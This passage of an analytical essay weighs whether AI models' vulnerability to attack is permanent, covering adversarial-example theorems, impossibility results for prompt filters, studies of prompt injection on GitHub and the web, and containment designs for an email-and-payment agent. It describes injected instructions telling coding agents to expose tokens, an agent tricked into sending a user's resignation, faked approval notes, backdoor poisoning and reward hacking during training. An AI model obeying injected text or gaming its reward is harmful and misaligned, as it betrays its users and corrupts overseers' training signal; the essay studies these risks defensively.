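The count of reported flaws depends on how well people search as well as on how many flaws exist, so a rising count does not show that software got worse. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and people find and report 5% of them in a year, or 50. With better tools they might find 20% and report 200, although the program was no worse. If developers repair everything reported, 800 flaws remain instead of 950, so the year with more reports leaves the program more secure. According to Zero Day Clock, a public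 scoreboard, the count has also grown partly because more organisations can now issue the official identifiers for flaws.

Something similar happened to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, after the discovery in 2014 of Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed private data on many web servers. The project became much more active, and its developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016. Few had been reported before Heartbleed, largely because little effort had gone into looking for them.

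More discoveries increase the danger if attackers use the flaws before developers repair them and users install the repairs. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, by VulnCheck's figures. If that share stays constant while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

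Repairing flaws takes longer than finding them. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found, partly because people had to check the most serious reports before passing them on. Mythos Preview was also far better at writing attacks than its predecessor, which had turned known flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

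Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may gain first, but they still expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, because defenders can find and fix flaws before releasing a program. They point to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs. Fuzzers became a standard part of defence, despite early worries that they would mostly help attackers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, but a fix protects every user who installs it.

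### Does machine learning meet the same conditions?

Cryptographers can define a successful attack exactly, and programmers can define a crash, but nobody has a comparable definition of harmful help from a model or of what makes an image a picture of a cat. Researchers do have an exact definition for attacks that make small changes to pixels, yet the best CIFAR-10 classifier still fails on about a quarter of images under attack. An exact definition therefore makes progress measurable but does not guarantee much of it. Developers may do better with narrower properties, such as rules about what the software around a model may do.

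Security engineers also rely on isolating and replacing parts. A company can switch to post-quantum algorithms without rewriting all the software that uses cryptography. Evtimov and colleagues found that engineers could not usefully divide a machine learning system into parts smaller than the model. This may change if interpretability researchers can extend their results on toy networks to real ones. The filters around a language model are already separate parts, and Anthropic added one to Fable 5 within weeks of the reported bypass.

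Repairs can eventually make a program secure only if it has a limited number of flaws. About 7% of security patches to open-source projects have failed to remove the flaw completely, but most patches remove a flaw without creating a new one. There is little evidence that neural networks have few enough flaws to fix them all. KataGo, for example, learned to handle the ring positions it had practised and then lost to new variations.

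Many attacks on a model may have a common cause. Programmers could prevent most memory errors without finding every one, and a new network design or training method might similarly remove a whole class of adversarial examples. Adversarial training already does this in part for small pixel changes. For prompt injection, the equivalent would be a reliable way to separate instructions from data. This separation solved SQL injection, but the NCSC doubts it is possible in current language models.

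The comparison is weakest on how much computation an attack takes. A little more computation by the user of a cipher can make an attack astronomically harder, whereas Howe and colleagues found that attackers could keep up with adversarial training by increasing their computation more slowly than the developer did. One reason is that an attacker cannot tell when a guessed key to a good cipher is nearly right, since changing one bit of the key changes about half of the output, but small adjustments to a network have to produce informative changes in its output or gradient descent could not train it. Cipher designers can also choose any reversible function that scrambles data well, while a classifier has to match existing categories.

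Software is a more realistic model for machine learning than cryptography, because it became more secure without giving the defender an exponential advantage. Defenders could benefit if AI reduced the computation needed to find attacks, since finding them took most of the computation in KataGo's nine-round defence. Attackers would benefit too, so defenders would gain a lasting advantage only if training against known attacks also blocked most future ones.

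## Are there limits that no amount of progress removes?

Cryptographers can prove that breaking certain ciphers is as hard as solving a well-studied problem. Many of the best-known theorems in machine learning instead show that under certain conditions every classifier has adversarial examples, or that no filter can catch every attack. Whether these limits are permanent in practice depends on whether real systems meet the conditions.

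### When almost every input is near an error

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first released as *Adversarial Spheres*). Each input is a point on one of two spheres in 500-dimensional space. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which one the point is on. After training on 50 million points, a network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A search still found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

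They proved that errors must be close by in this task unless they are extremely rare. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, as in the formula for certificates. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the distance is about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles it, to 0.21.

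If a model misclassifies even 1% of the points on a high-dimensional sphere, most of the other points lie close to an error. This is because nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point one picks as the north pole. A defender would keep the errors as far as possible from the other points by gathering them all in a cap around one pole. But a cap that holds 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where most of the other points are, and any other arrangement puts the errors even closer.

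The theorem assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly and that the classifier makes some errors. A simpler network, better suited to the task, learned to separate the spheres perfectly from unlimited training data, so it had no adversarial examples.

Real pictures do not cover a sphere evenly. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. In principle, a classifier could make about as many mistakes but keep them five times further away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the sphere result "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible". *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional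 Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses similar geometry to extend the results on networks with random weights to convolutional networks, but does not cover trained networks.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. They take any category to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random picture from that category is either misclassified or within a distance ε of an error, with probability at least

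1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here ε limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. U measures how tightly the category's pictures cluster. It is 1 if they are spread evenly over all possible images, and it grows as they are concentrated in a smaller region.

The guarantee depends almost entirely on U. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 brightness steps gives an ε of about 1.74, for which the formula guarantees something only if U is below about 2 billion. A category would exceed that limit if 31 of the 3,072 values always fell in the lower half of their range, even if its pictures were otherwise spread evenly. Real pictures are far more restricted than that, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves a related result, that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one category is concentrated in a similar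 way.

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that higher resolution alone does not make images easier to attack. Enlarging an image of a digit by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels adds dimensions, but the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion. Image complexity seems to matter more. Even after adversarial training, CIFAR-10 pictures were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with about the same number of pixel values. The researchers concluded that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change.

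In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated the geometric limit on robustness from the images in standard datasets. In most settings, the best robust classifiers of the time fell well short of it. Geometry therefore cannot be the only reason for their failures, although the estimate does not show that anyone could train a classifier that reaches the limit.

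### Accuracy against robustness

A different theorem, from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), concerns the accuracy a classifier can lose when it is made robust. It uses an invented task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one reliable feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each equal to y times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

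Suppose there are 10,000 weak features (d), each with a signal of 0.03 (η). A single weak feature is nearly useless because its noise is over thirty times larger than its signal. But averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise to 0.01 while the signal stays at 0.03, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained to maximize accuracy will use the average and largely ignore the reliable feature.

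An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, barely affects the reliable feature, which is always +1 or −1. But the attacker can shift the average from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes a classifier that uses the average wrong 99.9% of the time.

No cleverer classifier can avoid this. To be right 99% of the time, it must be right in at least four fifths of the 5% of cases where the reliable feature is wrong, and in those cases it has to side with the weak features. An attacker can take an ordinary input, on which the reliable feature is right, and reverse the weak ones. The result looks exactly like an input with the opposite label and a wrong reliable feature, so the classifier sides with the weak features again and gets it wrong. In general, a classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

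δ · p / (1 − p)

where p is how often the reliable feature is right. With p = 0.95, an accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature gets 95% with or without an attack. More data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself.

The theorem applies when no robust feature is good enough alone and the attacker can reverse the non-robust ones. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that standard image collections don't meet these conditions. They measured the gap between each picture and the nearest one from another category as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10 the smallest gap was 0.21, while attacks are usually limited to changing each value by 0.031. The gaps in three other collections were also several times the usual limit,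 apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy pictures.

If all pictures in different categories are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest category is perfectly accurate and also withstands any change smaller than r. Building this classifier would require every possible picture in each category, so the proof doesn't offer a practical method. But it suggests that robust classifiers lose accuracy on ordinary images because of how people train them. Yang and colleagues found that classifiers trained with robust methods did much better on their training images than on new ones, and that dropout, a standard remedy for this problem, narrowed the gap.

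A robust classifier can exist for a task even when no method can learn it from the examples available. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for a training set of any size, there are families of tasks where an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a perfectly robust one exists, yet every learning method gets an average robust accuracy below 51%. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs is such a task.

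### More examples and more parameters

Two further results set a price for robustness in data and in network size. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, considered two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions, one for each label. They set the overlap so that a single training example is enough for 99% accuracy. If an attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε, the number of examples n needed for robustness satisfies

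c₁ ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c₂ ε²√d

for some constants c₁ and c₂, over the range of ε where robustness is costly but possible. Apart from the logarithm, a hundred times as many dimensions means ten times as many examples, whichever learning method one uses.

The gap depends on the data. In a second task, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two can learn robustly from very few examples. Handwritten digits resemble this task because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white, which may be why they were the first images on which robust training worked well. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to resist attacks did so on almost all its training images but on only 47% of new ones.

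Progress can remove this limit, because developers can get more data. Much of the later improvement on CIFAR-10 came from extra photographs and synthetic images, which fits the theorem well.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a network has to be. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For a model with p parameters that fits n training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels would justify, they proved that L is at least about

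√(nd / p)

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the noise. With only n parameters, which can be enough to fit the examples, L is at least about √d. Keeping L constant takes about n × d parameters, or some 150 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost all points. The chance that one particular function with Lipschitz constant L fits n noisy labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). To have a good chance of including one that fits, a family of models must contain at least e^(nd/L²) functions. A family with p parameters contains only about e^p, ignoring logarithms, so p must be at least nd/L².

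Bubeck and Sellke used this to estimate that a robust ImageNet network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call the estimate highly speculative. They replaced d with a smaller effective dimension, because photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. Networks trained to be robust on ImageNet had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters at the time, so perhaps they were too small.

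Under this law, a small model cannot fit such data smoothly, but a large one can still fit it in a jagged way, and ordinary training does little to prevent that. The law therefore does not predict that larger models will be more robust, which agrees with the experiments in which size helped most after adversarial training. The model size needed for a smooth fit also grows with the number of training examples, so a developer who enlarges the network and the training set together may gain nothing by this measure.

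The proof also relies on assumptions that may not hold: noisy labels, a model that fits the noise, and data spread out roughly as on a high-dimensional sphere. A developer can avoid fitting the noise by stopping training early. Without the assumption about how the data are spread, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that about n parameters may be enough.

### Prompts and filters

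For language models, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that a prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. They treat the model's output as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt changes the weights, because text that P₋ would be more likely to produce is evidence for P₋. If each such sentence favours P₋ by at least β on average, on a logarithmic scale, there is a prompt that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋. Its length in sentences is

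(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

where ε is how far the behaviour may still differ from that of P₋. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, about five sentences are enough. Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds fewer than one and a half sentences. Safety training therefore raises the attacker's costs very slowly, at least in theory. It may even help the attacker by making the bad behaviour more distinct, which increases β. Wolf and colleagues found signs of this but left it as a conjecture.

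The condition that α is above zero is easy to meet, since language models assign at least a tiny probability to almost any text. The stronger assumption is that the model contains a distinct part that keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt. Nobody can extract such a part from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a second model to stand in for it. Their experiments on Llama 2 followed the predicted pattern, but tested traits such as agreeableness rather than willingness to help with weapons. The theorem also leaves out filters, limits on prompt length and account bans, and it does not imply that a prompt can elicit knowledge the model never had.

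Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no prompt filter works if it runs much faster than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to solve. If a harmful request is hidden in such a puzzle, the model has time to solve it and comply, but the filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. Blocking unintelligible prompts would not help, because the disguised prompts look like ordinary text.

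Real filters tend to be smaller and faster than the models they protect, and an encoding that only the main model understands poses a milder version of the same problem. But the theorem concerns models built to solve the puzzles and follow what they find, and Ball and colleagues admit that such models are contrived. The theorem also relies on the widely held but unproven assumption that time-lock puzzles are secure.

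A second filter could still check the model's answer. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on such filters, but it covers only answers whose harmfulness is itself hard to compute. A business plan with a subtly damaging effect might fit that description, but explicit instructions for making a weapon seem less likely to. Their results rule out a filter that works for every possible model and every kind of harm, but not one that works well for one model and one subject. They also do not cover monitors that can inspect the model's internal numerical values.

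### Results in the other direction

Some theorems guarantee robustness instead. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt. An adversary may shift the tasks by up to a distance ρ from those expected. For a simplified one-layer model, they proved that the worst-case error is at most

ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N

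plus a term that shrinks as 1/N. Here N is the number of examples in the prompt, d is the dimension of the task and m is the width of the model's attention heads, the parts that relate one token to another. For a fixed allowance of extra error, the guaranteed tolerable shift grows with √m, so heads four times as wide tolerate twice the shift.

This is consistent with the result of Wolf and colleagues, who let the attacker write a prompt as long as the attack needs. Zhang and colleagues limit the attacker in advance, much as the pixel limit does for images.

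The paper also reports tests of 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters, in which some of the examples in the prompt had the wrong label. In one family, accuracy stayed above 70% with up to 44% of the labels wrong for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and up to 59% for one with 3 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 3-billion one in a similar test. A model that still answers correctly when most labels are wrong is presumably relying on what it already knew, which is useful but is not what the theorem describes. The figures above 50% are also higher than the largest share of wrong labels the paper reports testing. The wrong labels were not chosen to do the most damage, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the models would perform against a capable attacker.

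Games that a program can play perfectly are a clearer counterexample to the idea that every system must be brittle, and some are much larger than noughts and crosses. Draughts on the standard 64-square board has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved by computer that a perfect player can always get at least a draw. An optimal strategy also exists for Go under any fixed finite set of rules, so KataGo's weakness to rings is not mathematically inevitable. But Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many to search, and nobody knows a shortcut to an optimal strategy.

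### Are people brittle too?

Researchers often cite people as proof that an accurate and robust classifier can exist. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than machines on some image tests, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. Human vision may therefore sacrifice some accuracy for robustness, as a classifier does when it relies on one robust feature. The comparison is also partly circular, because people supply the labels that count as correct.

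People show weak versions of the same effect. In the 2018 experiment, Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool several image networks at once and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People chose the wrong one of two labels more often than when the same alterations were applied upside down, so the pattern of the alterations mattered, not just the loss of image quality. With more time, people had little trouble with such pictures. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and asked questions such as which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 brightness steps.

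A slight bias in people's forced choices is a much less serious failure than a network calling a cat guacamole with 99% confidence. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, people also made far fewer errors than the best robust network. But all these attacks were developed on networks and then tried on people, because nobody can compute gradients through a human brain. The networks were therefore attacked directly, while people saw only transferred attacks, which the field considers a weak test. Human vision may have worse failures that nobody knows how to find.

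The evidence on images suggests that some brittleness may be universal, but that a much lower level than today's is possible. Conclusions about deception are harder to draw. Intelligent adults fall for swindlers, so general intelligence alone probably would not protect a language model from manipulation. A swindler gets only a few attempts at each victim, who may become suspicious, ask a friend or remember the last trick, whereas someone attacking a language model can start again with a fresh copy after every failure. An attack that works on one copy will probably also work on the rest.

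## Can a system be safe if the model inside it stays brittle?

Even if some brittleness is permanent, people may be able to prevent most of the harm. A car that keeps a record of where stop signs are can still stop when its detector misses one, and a bank that caps transfers limits its losses from fraud it fails to detect.

### When robustness is not worth its price

Raff, Benaroch and Farris defend this approach in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025, first version 2023). They argue that most applications face few real attackers and have cheaper protections, and that a robust model would make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

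To weigh those mistakes against the attacks, let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy it would lose by becoming robust. Raff and colleagues assume in robustness's favour that every attack fools the ordinary model and that attacks have no effect on the robust one. The ordinary model then gets (1 − p)(1 − A) + p of its inputs wrong, and the robust model gets 1 − A + z wrong. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models are equally good when

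z = pA

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust version has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier is 5.9 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary one. By the same calculation, about 6% of the images would have to be attacks before the robust classifier made fewer mistakes. It also fails on about a quarter of attacked images, which raises that share to about 7%.

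A successful attack often costs more than an ordinary mistake, however. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. With unequal costs, the robust model is the better choice if a successful attack costs more than

(1 − p)z / (p(A − z))

times as much as an ordinary mistake. If a 95% accurate model would lose one point of accuracy and one input in a thousand is an attack, this comes to about 11. The formula leaves out the cost of training. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, though Bartoldson and colleagues put the increase at only nine times per training step.

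Attackers often have easier options too. Someone with enough access to a hospital's computers to alter a scan and hide a cancer could simply change the patient's record. Raff and colleagues think that, for an average company, only evasion by someone with limited knowledge of the model is a realistic reason to want a robust model. These ratings are their judgement, and the one for poisoning looks too optimistic for language models. They thought an attacker who needed to change a lot of data would be better off trying something else, but Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

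Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight well-known cases. In one, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition, and took $77 million with false invoices. They recommended registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, which would work even if the face recognition stayed as easy to fool. Cylance's antivirus program was harder to protect this way, because anyone could install it at home and study it to learn which harmless-looking text would get malware accepted. A more robust model was therefore one of the few remedies available.

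They conclude that robust models should be a priority for banks and other organisations that offer attackers a large reward, for companies whose models other businesses build into their products, and for governments and their suppliers. They expect other companies to need robustness eventually, because attackers will turn to the model once a company has closed the easier routes. In 2020, Schneier predicted the opposite order, with attackers moving from the model to the software around it.

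### Attacks outside the laboratory

The argument depends heavily on how common attacks are. Researchers have recently begun to measure this for prompt injection.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. They looked for text that an AI agent receives but people cannot see on the page. They found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to agents. About two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and only 43, or one per 3.3 million items searched, were attacks on someone else's agent.

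At that rate, an agent that read a thousand random items a day would encounter an attack about once every nine years. By the formula above, a successful attack would have to do about 35,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake to justify losing one point of accuracy. Harm on that scale is implausible for an agent that only labels bug reports, but not for one that can change widely used software.

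Attackers choose their targets deliberately, though. More than half of the 43 attacks were aimed at a project's own agents, and about one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, which suggests the attacker had studied the project. In July 2026, for example, someone hid an instruction in a bug report for Google's Gemini CLI project, telling its agent to expose an access token.

When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After the researchers removed the hidden comments, none of the models carried out any of the attacks. The search could not find attacks written in visible text.

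Injections on the wider web also seem to be rare and mostly crude. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found them on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, or about one in 124,000. Site operators had placed 81% of them on their own sites, often to protect content from AI systems or detect bots. In tests with 13 models, small models that received a page as plain text followed the injections at most 8% of the time. The rate was about 1% or less when the models also received the page's structure.

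In April 2026 Google reported similar results from its own search, which found mainly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few malicious injections were unsophisticated, but their number rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated, because agents can now do more for an attacker and AI has made attacks cheaper.

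The success rates are probably low because attackers have made little effort so far. Nasr and colleagues did far better with attacks adapted to each defence. None of these searches covered private email, where an assistant that handles money would be most exposed.

### What the NCSC and OpenAI expect

In a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He advised developers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can use, and to limit those tools with ordinary software. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model. He also warned that companies could repeat the history of SQL injection. Many websites came to depend on databases before their owners had protected them, and a decade of breaches followed.

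Two weeks later OpenAI conceded the same about its browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), and compared prompt injection to online scams.

Later statements have been no more hopeful. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". The NCSC published interim guidance on agents in August 2026. It tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, and not to rely on the model's built-in safety features, according to Heaton (2026) in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*.

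OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it recommended designing systems to limit the damage when manipulation succeeds. It still expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, though such a model would still not be immune.

### An assistant that reads email and sends money

Suppose an assistant can read its user's email and make payments from the user's bank account. A stranger sends an email containing a hidden instruction to transfer money.

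One option is to rely on the model to ignore the instruction. OpenAI trains its Atlas agent to resist attacks devised by another model, which learns by trial and error and can see the agent's private reasoning. In one test, the agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply, but it read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. This kind of training doesn't restrict what the user can do with the agent, but even a low failure rate can let many attacks through. If an injection works one time in a thousand, an attacker who sends it to 100,000 users can expect to succeed about 100 times.

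Another option is to disable the assistant's payment tool once it has read a stranger's email. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger has no right to make payments from the user's account, so ordinary software disables the tool, and no wording in the email can turn it back on. The restriction must also cover text derived from the email, so if the assistant saves a summary and reads it the next day, it must lose the payment tool again. But the assistant can then no longer pay a bill that arrives by email, which may be what the user most wanted it to do. The Record notes that the rule's proponent accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

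The assistant could instead ask the user to approve each payment, as Atlas does before purchases. The approval screen must show the actual payee and amount, because an injection could alter the model's description of them. Approval takes the user's time, and people who approve many payments may stop checking them. A convincing false invoice may also fool the user. DIGIT reports that the NCSC has also warned that agents act faster than people can meaningfully review.

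Developers can also split the assistant in two. One model reads the email but has no tools, and can only fill in a form with the payee, amount and due date. A second model can make payments but sees only the user's request and the completed form. Ordinary software checks that the form contains only those three items and that the user has paid this account before. An attacker can still get a false amount onto the form, but cannot add an instruction or a new payee. The assistant can no longer help with anything outside these limits, such as a landlord's request to pay a deposit into a new account.

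A spending limit is simpler. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer limits the refunds they can give, because some customers will inevitably deceive them. With a limit of $200 a day, a user who takes a week to notice a fraud loses at most $1,400, however good the attack was. The limit would also block larger legitimate payments, such as rent. And the same attack may work on every copy of the assistant. With 100,000 users, the losses could reach $20 million in a day, so the provider would also need a limit on total payments or an alarm for unusual patterns.

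All of these designs also have to guard against harm other than payments. An assistant that cannot pay anyone could still leak bank details by replying to an email or opening a web address that contains them. If ChatGPT detects that information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

A combination would probably suit most people. The assistant could automatically pay small bills to familiar accounts and ask the user before making any other payment. The model would be just as easy to fool, but an attacker could steal only a small amount without the user's approval.

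### Agents with broad access

These protections work because the developer knows in advance which actions are dangerous. An agent that controls a browser can do almost anything its user can do online, so nobody can write a specific rule for every harmful action. OpenAI acknowledges that such agents are useful because they are general, and that this also broadens the risks. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need and to avoid broad requests, such as telling it to deal with their email. But many people want an agent so that they can make broad requests. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to restrict their agents less than security requires.

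Approval can also fail if an attacker can fake it. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden notes in 10 GitHub projects. The notes recorded approvals or skipped checks for the projects' own agents. Anyone who can comment on a project can write a similar note, so an approval is useful only if it arrives through a channel attackers cannot write to.

### Help that cannot be taken back

Containment works best when someone can undo the damage. A bank can sometimes recover a payment, and a company can cancel a leaked access token, but nobody can recall instructions for making a weapon once a model has given them out. Taking away the model's tools would not help, because the harm comes from the answer itself. In the cost formula, the harm from one such attack could be large enough to justify making the model robust even if attacks were extremely rare.

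Filters and account bans reduce the number of successful attacks, but one may be enough to cause serious harm. Developers can go further by giving a model only to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or by removing dangerous material from the training data. Restricting access excludes many people with legitimate uses, and removing the material may make the model less helpful to researchers who work in that field.

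### Models that train other models

Limiting permissions does even less to protect a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. A reward model needs no tools or private data and outputs only a score. But training makes the other model more likely to produce high-scoring answers, so errors in the scores can change that model's behavior.

Suppose a reward model gives a bad answer a high score once in every 10,000 answers. A tester who checks 1,000 random answers has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. A model that produces 10 million answers during training will produce about 1,000 such answers, and each time training will make similar answers more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Such errors may be easy to find, since Tamber and colleagues could often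 raise a bad answer's score above a good one's with random edits.

The pressure on the scoring model depends on how developers use it. Training a model only to imitate human examples doesn't reward it for fooling a scorer. If developers use the scorer only to test finished models, training puts no direct pressure on the scorer. But if they keep discarding versions that fail and trying again, they may still end up selecting a model that fools it.

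Gleave doubted that people could correct a reward model fast enough during training. They can correct it only as long as they can recognise bad answers themselves. Replacing the reward model afterwards does not undo the damage, because training has already changed the parameters of the model that learned from it.
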